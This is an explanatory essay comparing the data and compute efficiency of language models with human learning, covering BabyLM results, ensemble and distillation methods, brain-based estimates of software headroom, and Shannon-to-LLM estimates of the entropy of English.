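People may need so few words partly because their brains do more computation for each one. Someone who hears 12,700 words and reads for an hour each day takes in about 3 × 10^8 words in thirty years. If the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, it performs about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per word. Training a language model that uses 10^11 parameters for each token takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^11 per word. The brain's figure is about 4,000 times higher.

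The true ratio is probably much smaller, because most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language. Hearing and reading those words takes a little over two hours a day, about a tenth of a person's life, and even then much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and running the body. If a tenth of the brain worked on language during those hours, it would use 3 × 10^13 FLOP per word, about 40 times as much as the model. The brain's rate of computation is uncertain by two orders of magnitude in either direction, so the ratio could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 4,000.

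Researchers can test the idea on machines by holding the text fixed and increasing the computation.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits training text to roughly what a child encounters. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' 100-million-word collection, which contains 29 million words of speech to children, along with children's books, film subtitles, conversations and simplified Wikipedia articles. Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition to the equivalent of ten passes over a full-sized collection.

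The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. GLUE tests language understanding, including reading comprehension, after some further training on each task. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world. Other tests measure whether a model can keep track of what is in a set of boxes, or whether the words it gives a low probability are the ones that slow human readers down.

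In 2025 a plain GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words averaged 55.4 on the language tasks. The best version of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, scored 63.0. No new Strict entry beat it, and the winning one, a diffusion model that learns by restoring masked text, scored 58.4. On the smaller track, the winner mostly hid the tokens that its model predicted least accurately, and scored 58.3 with only 10 million words. GPT-2 scored lower with ten times as much text, so on this average the better method improved data efficiency more than tenfold. But the organisers included GPT-2 as a naive baseline, and tuning it carefully would probably shrink the difference.

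How these models compare with people depends on the test. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models limited to 100 million words performed comparably on BLiMP to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, every entry scored below humans. On EWoK, the entries did little better than guessing.

For 2026, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In tests by BLiMP's creators, individual people agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time. The May score is early, so it is weak evidence of how the year's best models compare with people.

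These models use far less computation than the brain. GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats, which is roughly 10^10 FLOP per distinct word. This is 3,000 times less than even the reduced estimate for the brain. A model can therefore learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from as many words as a child hears, with much less computation than the brain uses. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger Is Not Always Better*, drew a similar conclusion about data, based on the first contest, but added that the models do not yet learn in a cognitively plausible way. For example, no child hears every sentence ten times, as these models do.

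### Buying data efficiency with computation

More computation might still help with the skills these models lack. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation.

The usual ways of using more computation, extra passes over the text and larger models, helped at first but soon led to overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training text and does worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

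Overfitting became manageable with much stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and followed the formula

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / *N*^1.02

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. According to this fit, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

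Kim and colleagues got past that limit with ensembles, training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. This probably works because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters were enough to get below a loss of 3.43. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss for which the standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gave a loss of 3.17, for which the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text. The 5.17 figure depends on several layers of fitted curves, whereas an actual ensemble achieved the 3.75. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the advantage stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows.

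Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distillation avoids most of it. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even distilling a single model into a new one of the same size produced a model that performed better than the first.

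Slowrun is an open contest on a similar problem, with 100 million tokens and no limit on computation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters and saved a copy after every two passes through the data. They raised and lowered the learning rate in between so that the copies would differ, and trained each new copy partly to imitate the previous one. They then combined the copies into an ensemble, giving more weight to those that improved its predictions on held-out text. After 960 passes, the ensemble matched what nanochat, an open-source training recipe, would achieve with 12.9 times as much text. On three question-answering tests, the average factor was 16.

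| Method | Distinct tokens | Data efficiency | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.09 | tuned standard recipe |
| Five models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75 | tuned standard recipe |
| Eight separate models, 256 passes in all (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 10 | nanochat |
| q0, 256 passes | 100 million | about 12 | nanochat |
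| q0, 960 passes | 100 million | about 12.9 | nanochat |

Much of the increase from 3.75 to 12.9 may come from the change of reference rather than progress. An ordinary ensemble of eight models already scores about 10 against nanochat, so the new techniques in q0 added less than 30% to that score.

Other improvements have been smaller. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on ordinary text and on copies with some tokens masked, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It also found that diffusion models, which earlier researchers had considered better at learning from scarce text, lose their advantage once ordinary models get enough weight decay.

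At 960 passes, q0 uses about 10^13 FLOP per distinct token, which is more than ten times what the model with 10^11 parameters uses and within a factor of about two of the reduced estimate for the brain. But returns are diminishing quickly, since going from 256 to 960 passes took 3.75 times as much computation and raised data efficiency by only about 8%. If that trend continued up to the brain's full 3 × 10^15 FLOP per word, the data efficiency factor would rise from 12.9 to about 17. This is a crude extrapolation from two rounded figures for one model size, but it suggests that more computation with these methods would not close a gap of 4 to 5 OOMs. If the brain's extra computation makes it sample-efficient, the brain must use that computation differently.

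### Priors from artificial data

A better starting point might reduce the amount of text a model needs more than extra passes do. Researchers have tried to give models a simple substitute for the brain's inherited priors by training them on artificial patterns before they see any language.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to fixed local rules), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best first stage, a model needed only about 60% as many tokens, including those from the first stage, to match the final loss of a model trained on language alone.

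However, the models hardly improved on language tests. Starting with a type of cellular automaton, the most promising option, raised scores by 0.4 percentage points without further training on the tasks and 0.7 points with it, but both gains could be due to chance. Starting with English Wikipedia instead raised scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points. Even starting with random numbers lowered the loss slightly, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't come from structure.

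In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found a more mundane explanation for an earlier result, in which artificial data from cellular automata improved a model's perplexity, a measure derived from loss, by 5.4%. After reproducing the result, they changed the size of the random numbers used to initialize the model's token representations. This improved the model without artificial data by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

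Artificial data helped when text was very scarce and the extra computation was not counted. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models trained first on automata or nested brackets did better than the best models trained without them, but with 1 billion tokens the benefit was gone. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, artificial data never lowered the loss on text. Even with only 100 million distinct tokens, it was better to use the computation for more passes over the text.

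The models also lost much of their skill at the artificial patterns once training on text began. Mixing in artificial data throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve performance on text. These experiments show that the simple patterns tried so far are a poor substitute for the brain's own priors, but they provide little evidence about what those priors are.

### Learning from a child's point of view

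Text models also lack a child's visual input. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. The model learned to represent a frame and an utterance similarly if they occurred together and differently if they did not.

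The researchers tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's recordings. It chose the right frame 62% of the time across 22 words, whereas guessing would score 25%. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%, although its training data included no images of this child's home. On clean photographs of 64 kinds of objects, the child's model scored only 35%. It had learned to connect words with things in familiar surroundings, but was much worse at recognizing new examples.

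Emin Orhan and Lake also trained vision models on 200 hours of one child's recordings, without any words. On average, the best of them performed about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models later trained on BabyView, which has hundreds of hours of recordings from more children, improved with more video but still performed worse than models trained on curated images.

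These results do not show how sample-efficiently children learn to see. Two hundred hours is just over 1% of a child's waking time in the first four years, so the models may do badly because they were trained on so little video. But the camera moved with the child's head, so the models also benefited from the child's choices about where to look.

### Which skills still need more data

Machines have nearly closed the gap with people in grammar, but most of the gap in broad ability remains. By Mandal and colleagues' measure, q0 learns from 100 million tokens what nanochat would learn from 1.3 billion, but Motif 3 trained on 12.5 trillion, nearly 10,000 times that 1.3 billion. The best methods for learning from limited text therefore close about one of the five orders of magnitude between a child and a current model. Some of the remaining gap reflects knowledge that no 13-year-old has, but nobody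 has worked out how much of it does.

Models trained on 100 million words are especially weak at learning from a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues considered giving the BabyLM entries examples in a prompt instead of training them further on each task, but found that the models could not reliably learn this way. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for learning from a prompt formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A BabyLM entry may not read that much even with repeats, so extra passes over the data might be enough. They also describe a study of conversational norms, such as being relevant and saying no more than necessary, in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

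Models trained on small datasets also learn uncommon facts poorly. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and gave them multiple-choice questions. They estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that mentioned both of the things it connects, such as a country and its capital. The models answered 79% to 89% of questions correctly when the count was at least 1,024, but only 26% to 33% when it was lower. In all four designs, the larger model scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher on the less common facts but had no consistent advantage on the common ones. More computation per word may therefore help a model learn from fewer mentions. People can remember a fact after hearing it once, but they also forget a great deal, and the study did not test people on the same text and questions.

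## The brain as proof that better learning is possible

A person learns to talk, drive, do algebra and hold down a job with perhaps 10^24 FLOP of brain activity. If an AI system needs 100 times as much computation to learn the same things, then a method at least 100 times as efficient must exist, because people already use it. This argument has five premises:

1. A brain reaches a given ability with about 10^24 FLOP.
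2. An AI system of equal ability needs more.
3. The brain's operations and a computer's FLOP are comparable.
4. The count leaves out nothing essential.
5. The brain's method could run on chips without a large penalty from memory traffic or irregular connections.

If all five are true, software headroom is at least the ratio of the two totals, even if nobody knows how the brain learns. If any is false, the brain doesn't prove that there is plenty of headroom, though there may still be.

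### Subtracting one total from the other

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares the compute needed to train an AI that could fully automate AI research with the compute of a human lifetime. Its "very toy calculation" puts training at 10^28 FLOP, 4 OOMs more than a human lifetime. Because both totals are uncertain, Forethought gives a range of 2 to 6 OOMs for the gap. Its earlier essay on physical limits assumed 10^29 FLOP for a future GPT-6, which makes the gap 5 OOMs. That figure assumed GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2.

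OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic made an exception in December 2026, when Kaplan and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. For those models the gap is at most about 2 OOMs, and it is probably smaller for some, since McCandlish added that many used considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also expected more Claude models to be regulated if lawmakers lowered their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that some of the models fall between the two figures.

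The forum user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. However, the disclosure applies only to "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of unreleased and undocumented models, replied that Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. He considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP possible for Fable 5, which would make the gap about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

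The table shows how the gap also depends on the brain's total, for which Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate alone spans four OOMs.

| Training compute of the AI | Gap if a lifetime takes 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (the lower threshold) | 3 OOMs | 1 | −1 |
| 10^26 (the limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10^28 (Forethought, automated AI research) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
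| 10^29 (Forethought, GPT-6) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

When Forethought wrote, the argument guaranteed some headroom even if the brain used 10^26 FLOP, but with Anthropic's figures it no longer does. At a sixfold gain each year, four orders of magnitude of headroom would last about five years, and two would last about two and a half.

### Why a small gap does not mean a ceiling is near

The estimated gap can shrink because developers made progress or because the original estimate was wrong. If developers reduce the compute needed for an ability from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP, they have used up 2 of the 4 OOMs of improvement that the brain shows are possible. If 10^28 was a bad guess and the ability only ever needed 10^26, the gap was always 2 OOMs. Forethought's figures were assumptions about future systems, so the difference between them and Anthropic's disclosure does not measure progress.

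We learn nothing in either case about methods better than the brain's. Suppose developers eventually use exactly 10^24 FLOP to match a person. The brain would then no longer guarantee that further improvement is possible, but the next improvement might be just as easy to find as the last.

Chess programs went through something similar. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion while examining about 200 million positions per second. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 played at grandmaster level on a mobile phone while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. These programs improved at playing rather than learning, but they show that a program can become about four orders of magnitude more efficient after reaching human level. According to 机器之心, Kaplan similarly thinks a developer might stay at the frontier of AI without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

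### Which ability, and which human

The premise that an AI needs more computation than the human brain to reach the same ability is hard to test, because no current model has the same mix of abilities as a person. Current models beat experts at many kinds of mathematics and know more facts than any person, but they learn slowly on the job. How a 10^26 FLOP training run compares with human learning therefore depends on which ability is being compared.

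The 2 OOMs from the subtraction could be a minimum or a maximum for the gap, depending on which ability we mean. In mathematics, a model that beats the experts used more computation than it needed to match them, so the gap for expert-level mathematics is less than 2 OOMs and could even be negative. When a model trained with 10^26 FLOP still falls short of people, as in learning a job, the gap is more than 2 OOMs. It may have no definite size if current methods would fall short with any amount of computation.

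For a narrow ability, the comparison also depends on which part of a human life we count. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II better than nearly all human players with about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the computation a brain performs in thirty years of life. If we count only the ten thousand hours (3.6 × 10^7 seconds) a professional player might spend practicing, the brain performs about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and AlphaStar used nearly three times as much. The first count includes unrelated learning, such as learning to walk, while the second leaves out childhood learning that helps with the game. AlphaStar also started by imitating records of human games, which neither count includes.

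Comparing people and models on a broad ability avoids having to divide up a lifetime, but no single person has the breadth of a large language model. Suppose a model did the work of 100 different specialists. Their lifetimes add up to 10^26 FLOP, as much as the model's training. Much of that is the same childhood repeated 100 times, and a machine that learned as a brain does could go through it once and be copied. With 20 shared years and 10 years of separate training for each specialist, the total is 1,020 years, or 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which reduces the gap to a factor of about three. Current models don't match all 100 specialists at everything, but the example shows how much of a 2-OOM gap could come from comparing a generalist with one person.

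Learning on the job is the strongest case that better learning is possible, although machines are better at part of the task. A new employee who reads 750,000 words of manuals at 250 words a minute needs 50 hours, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A model that uses 10^11 parameters per token can read the same manuals with about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, not counting the extra computation that long inputs require. However, the model usually retains what it read only while the text is in its input or in notes it can consult later. The employee also gets better at the work over months of practice and correction. Developers can retrain a model on its mistakes, but nobody has shown that this turns a few hundred varied experiences into lasting skill as reliably as a person does. If today's methods can't do this at any affordable scale, there is real room to improve learning on the job, though we can't express it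 as a ratio.

The best mathematicians have brains of about the usual size that run at about the usual speed, so their lifetimes also take about 10^24 FLOP. Comparing AI with an outstanding person instead of a typical one therefore raises the level of ability without raising the computation. This estimate leaves out the billions of other people humanity had to raise to produce these mathematicians. Raising them was a search, like evolution, and a developer who found out what made the mathematicians exceptional would not have to repeat it.

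A comparison of training compute at equal ability must also account for the compute each learner uses once trained. Forethought assumes that its AI matches a human expert per unit of computation after training. If the AI had to run at 10^17 FLOP/s to match an expert whose brain uses 10^15, comparing only training compute would miss this hundredfold disadvantage. Today's models tend to need less compute to run than the brain. One that uses 10^11 parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. Developers achieve some of this reduction by overtraining, which uses more training compute, so part of the gap in training compute is their choice.

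The argument fails for next-token prediction loss, a common measure. Language models already predict the next token of ordinary text better than people do, so the brain is not evidence of how efficiently a learner could reach the models' loss.

### Whether the operations are comparable

Brains and computers may work so differently that the amount of computation one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) makes this objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in an imagined dialogue with people who forecast AI by counting the brain's operations.

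His main example is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in a fraction of a second must take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate this by doing the parallel operations one after another, but slow processors working side by side cannot always imitate a long chain of steps. For example, a computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million with about 20 comparisons, by checking the middle of the list, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A machine that has to finish in one step must compare the name with all million entries at once.

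Yudkowsky argues that precision creates a similar imbalance, because exact components can easily imitate noisy ones, but exact work takes many noisy components. He also thinks evolution has had too little time to make general intelligence efficient. By his account, the brain's computation uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and neurons are far older than distinctively human thinking.

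The energy comparison is the weakest of these points. Much of the brain's energy goes into pumping ions back across cell membranes after each signal, which has no direct bearing on how many FLOP a machine would need to do the same job. A machine's speed and precision are better reasons to expect that it could need fewer operations than a brain. But graphics chips limit this benefit because, like the brain, they reach their peak speed only by doing thousands of operations at once. An algorithm whose steps must mostly run one after another might need few FLOP and still leave most of the chip idle.

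If Yudkowsky is right, a skilled programmer would need less computation than the brain uses, and learning could improve by more than the gap between AI models and the brain. His objection therefore counts against using the brain to estimate the possible improvement, but supports using it as a minimum. However, if single neurons perform complicated computations that matter for learning, the brain's total computation could exceed that of any AI model, and the brain would no longer prove that better learning is possible.

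### What a fair count includes

A person's learning also depends on evolution and on other people. If engineers can work out what evolution built into the brain, we can leave out the search that discovered it. Help from other people is harder to account for.

Counting the time of parents and teachers hardly changes the total computation used for human learning. If adults give a child five hours of attention a day for 15 years, their brains perform about 10^23 FLOP in those hours, a tenth of the child's own lifetime total. But the adults can teach only because they spent their lifetimes learning, and they learned from earlier generations. Including all of that earlier learning would make the human total far larger.

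The same problem arises for AI. A language model learns from text that people have written, and a distilled model also learns from another model. Nesov suspects that one version of Claude Opus learned partly from the larger Mythos model. The comparison is fair if we count the teachers' training on both sides or on neither. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP is for single training runs, and the figure of 10^24 FLOP is for a single person, so the two are roughly alike in this respect.

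People also learn from surroundings that nobody has to simulate. When a child drops a cup, the child's brain doesn't have to compute where the pieces land, but training a machine in a detailed simulation would require that computation too. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes considers the separate possibility that a learner might need tens of thousands of hours with a real robot, which more computation couldn't speed up. He thinks this is very unlikely, and expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end. If he is wrong, a developer could match the brain's efficiency in FLOP and still wait years for each result.

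### Running the brain's method on chips

The FLOP total includes only arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory. Language models suit graphics chips because a chip can load a block of parameters once and use it on thousands of tokens. In the brain, spikes arrive at scattered synapses at irregular times, so a program that worked the same way might use each number it fetches only once.

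Training a brain-like model could be expensive. Cannell estimated that it would take around 1,000 graphics chips just to provide enough memory. Modern graphics chips can each perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 1,000 of them could perform 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times the central estimate for the brain. If slow memory limited training to the speed of a living brain, it would occupy the chips for thirty years. In that time, they could have performed 10^27 FLOP of ordinary calculation, more than it takes to train most of the 2026 Claude models. The brain's method would still need only 10^24 FLOP, but the developer would have to pay for the chips even when they were idle.

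Byrnes is more optimistic about speed. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so a run ten times as large on similar hardware would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than thirty years of life. At that speed, the 1,000 chips would have a total capacity of about 10^25 FLOP, and the penalty would fall from 3 OOMs to about 1. But this requires the brain's algorithm to divide among chips as easily as AlphaStar's did.

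To check whether traffic between chips would prevent this, Byrnes imagines dividing a brain among 400 chips, each simulating a cube about 13.5 millimetres wide. Most nerve fibres are short enough to stay within one cube. He calculates that 8 × 10^9 to 1.6 × 10^11 signals per second would cross between cubes in a brain running at normal speed, about 3 orders of magnitude fewer than AI Impacts estimated for all the brain's connections. Traffic between chips is therefore probably manageable, though this doesn't reduce the traffic between each chip and its own memory.

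A programmer might reduce that traffic too, for example by storing all of a neuron's outgoing connections together, or by training many copies on different experiences while they share one set of connection strengths. Specially designed chips could keep memory next to the circuits that use it, but software headroom is measured with hardware held fixed, so a gain that depends on new chips would not count. The central gap is only 2 OOMs, so a memory penalty of 1 to 3 OOMs could remove half or all of the practical saving.

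### From a proof to a forecast

Even if every premise holds, the brain shows only that an efficient method exists. Yudkowsky's main complaint about biological anchors is that people use this to predict when strong AI will arrive. His example is Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by around 2010. Computers reached it in 2008. Moravec also expected strong AI at about that time, but it did not arrive.

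Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how the computing power needed changes with that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph but knew almost nothing about the other two. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's far more elaborate report had a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

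Cotra had already answered part of this objection in the report. She estimated when companies could afford to train a very large model with roughly familiar methods, and argued that somebody would take that route or a cheaper one by then. A surprising new method would bring the date forward, so her calculation could still serve as a soft upper limit on the time or computation required.

Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the familiar route leads to human-level intelligence. He suspected that a larger version of the GPT design, trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since gone far past that level. On Anthropic's index of general capability, 机器之心 reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 176 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers also changed their methods, especially by adding large amounts of reinforcement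 learning, so these results do not test his exact prediction. But the newer systems were developed from the ones he doubted, which favours Cotra's view that the familiar route was worth estimating.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's report held up, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Cotra allowed in her reply that the forecast might be too late, though much of the error seems to come from faster improvement in familiar methods, not from the radically different design that Yudkowsky expected.

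## The entropy of written language, from Shannon to language models

We can't use the brain to estimate how much lower a language model's loss could go, but there must be a limit, because text is never fully predictable. A sentence that begins "I had lunch with my" might continue with "sister", "boss" or "lawyer", and a reader can learn how likely each word is but not which one the writer will choose. The entropy rate is the average surprise that remains for the best possible predictor, and no training method can push a model's expected loss on new text below it. Since 1951, upper estimates of this rate for English have fallen to about 0.6 bits per character. Nobody has found a dependable lower estimate, so we don't know how much further loss could fall.

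### Why a predictor's loss overestimates entropy

The entropy of a random event is the average surprise of someone who knows the true probabilities *p* of its outcomes:

H = −Σ *p* log2 *p*

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits.

In text, the probabilities depend on what came before. Suppose a program writes laughter by tossing a fair coin for each syllable, "ha" for heads and "ho" for tails, producing strings like "hahohoha". Someone who knows only how often each letter occurs would be surprised by 1.5 bits per character on average. Someone who also looks at the previous letter knows that an "h" follows every vowel and that each vowel is a coin toss, which lowers the average to 0.5 bits. Looking further back doesn't help, because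 the tosses are independent, so the entropy rate is 0.5 bits per character.

A real predictor has to use its own probabilities *q* in place of the true ones. Its expected loss is

−Σ *p* log2 *q* = H + Σ *p* log2(*p*/*q*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if *q* and *p* are the same. For example, someone who believes the 90% coin is fair has a loss of 1 bit per toss. Someone who believes it lands heads 99% of the time has an average loss of 0.68 bits, because each tails adds a loss of 6.64 bits. Both averages are above the entropy of 0.47 bits. A predictor's loss on a long sample of new text is therefore an upper estimate of the entropy rate, but it doesn't show how much lower a better predictor's loss could be.

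### Guessing letters and betting on them

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, first tried to estimate the entropy of English by counting how often letters and short sequences of letters occur. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Using the actual frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.14 bits, using pairs lowers it to 3.56, and using triples lowers it to about 3.3. Counting longer sequences soon becomes impractical, since there are 2 × 10^14 possible sequences of ten characters even with only letters and spaces. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon instead used people's knowledge of spelling, grammar and common phrases.

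Shannon asked a subject to guess the next character in passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and to keep guessing until they got it right. When the subject could see the previous 100 characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100 and the second was right 7 times.

The numbers of guesses contain the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct every letter from them. The entropy of these numbers is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

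A simplified case shows where the lower bound comes from. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%. Every position might offer the same 80–20 choice between two letters, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. But perhaps 60% of positions are certain and the other 40% are even choices between two letters. The guesses would come out the same, with an entropy of only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that an arrangement like this one always gives the lowest entropy that fits the guesses. If *q_i* is the share of characters that take *i* guesses, then

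Σ *i*(*q_i* − *q_(i+1)*) log2 *i* ≤ H ≤ −Σ *q_i* log2 *q_i*

With 100 characters of context, this gave a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character. With 14 characters, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1. The samples were small enough for chance to affect the results. For instance, the upper bound rose from 1.7 to 2.1 when the context grew from 13 to 14 characters, although more context cannot make an ideal predictor worse. The lower bound is guaranteed only for an ideal guesser, but Shannon judged from rough calculations that its formula was loose enough to make up for human mistakes.

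In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character, because the order of someone's guesses does not reveal how confident they are. A player divided all their money among the 27 possible characters, and the game paid 27 times the stake on the correct one. A player who put a third of their money on the correct character ended up with nine times as much as before. If a player starts with one dollar and has *S* dollars after *n* characters, the estimated entropy is log2 27 − (log2 *S*)/*n* bits per character.

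*Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski, 2016) reports that the 12 players averaged 1.34 bits per letter. At that rate, a typical player's imaginary fortune grew nearly elevenfold with each letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Cover and King's upper bound as 1.25 bits. People tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which raises the estimate. The method provides no lower bound.

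### Letting computers predict

Experiments with people covered at most a few hundred letters. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) tested a computer program on nearly six million characters from 500 documents published in 1961. The program predicted each word from the two before it, using frequencies from 583 million words of other text. The researchers themselves called looking at only three words at a time "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view. The program's loss of 1.75 bits per character was worse than the human results but statistically more reliable.

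Takahira and colleagues tried to estimate the entropy rate itself. They used a compression program that starts with no information about a language and improves its predictions as it processes more text. They ran it on increasingly long stretches of 20 text collections in six languages, the largest collection being 7.8 gigabytes. They then fitted a curve to the falling number of bits per character and extended it to infinite length. On random coin tosses, the method gave almost exactly one bit per toss, which is the correct value. For English, it gave 1.13 bits per character with the best-fitting formula for the curve and 1.30 with an older formula, a difference of 15%.

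A more serious weakness of this extrapolation was that the program could not use patterns longer than 32 characters, so even with infinite text it would never have learned to use information from the previous page. The 1.13 bits describe the limit for that kind of program, and language models have since gone far below it.

A language model can compress text too. Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to encode text in a file whose length is almost exactly the model's total surprise in bits. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) followed their approach with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The largest one tested, with 14 billion parameters, compressed English news articles from 2026 to 0.60 bits per byte and a papal encyclical from May 2026 to 0.56. (Most characters in English text take up one byte.) The models came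 out about a year before these texts, so they could not have memorized them, though an encyclical usually quotes scripture and older church documents that a model may have memorized. The size of a working compression program would also include the model's parameters, which take up far more space than the articles. An estimate of entropy can leave them out because the model was fixed before the text existed.

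The best of these results are at or slightly below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. They don't contradict it, because it applied to a different text and to predictors that could see only 100 characters. But it was the only lower bound among these estimates, and models have now reached that level. On the news articles, Greene's model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.80 bits and the one with 4 billion scored 0.66, both worse than the largest model, so models with more than 14 billion parameters would probably do better still.

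### Converting loss into bits per character

Developers usually report loss in nats per token. A nat is the unit of surprise based on natural logarithms, and it equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. To get bits per character, we also need the average number of characters per token.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token when predicting 925 stories from Reddit. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss was 3.69 bits per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that a related Llama model used one token for every 4.03 characters of narrative text. If the ratio is similar for the Reddit stories, the loss was 3.69/4.03, or about 0.92 bits per character.

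Losses per token are hard to compare across families of models because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If another model's tokenizer put five characters of the same stories into each token, and the model predicted the text equally well, its loss would be 3.18 nats per token, which looks much worse than 2.56. The number of characters per token also varies with the text. The Llama tokenizer averages 4.79 characters per token on web pages but 3.92 on old poetry, so the same loss per token means 22% more bits per character for the poems.

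A smaller complication is that some text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Brown and colleagues give the example of "bedrock", which could be one token or two. The word's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of both divisions, but researchers usually score only one, so they slightly overstate the loss.

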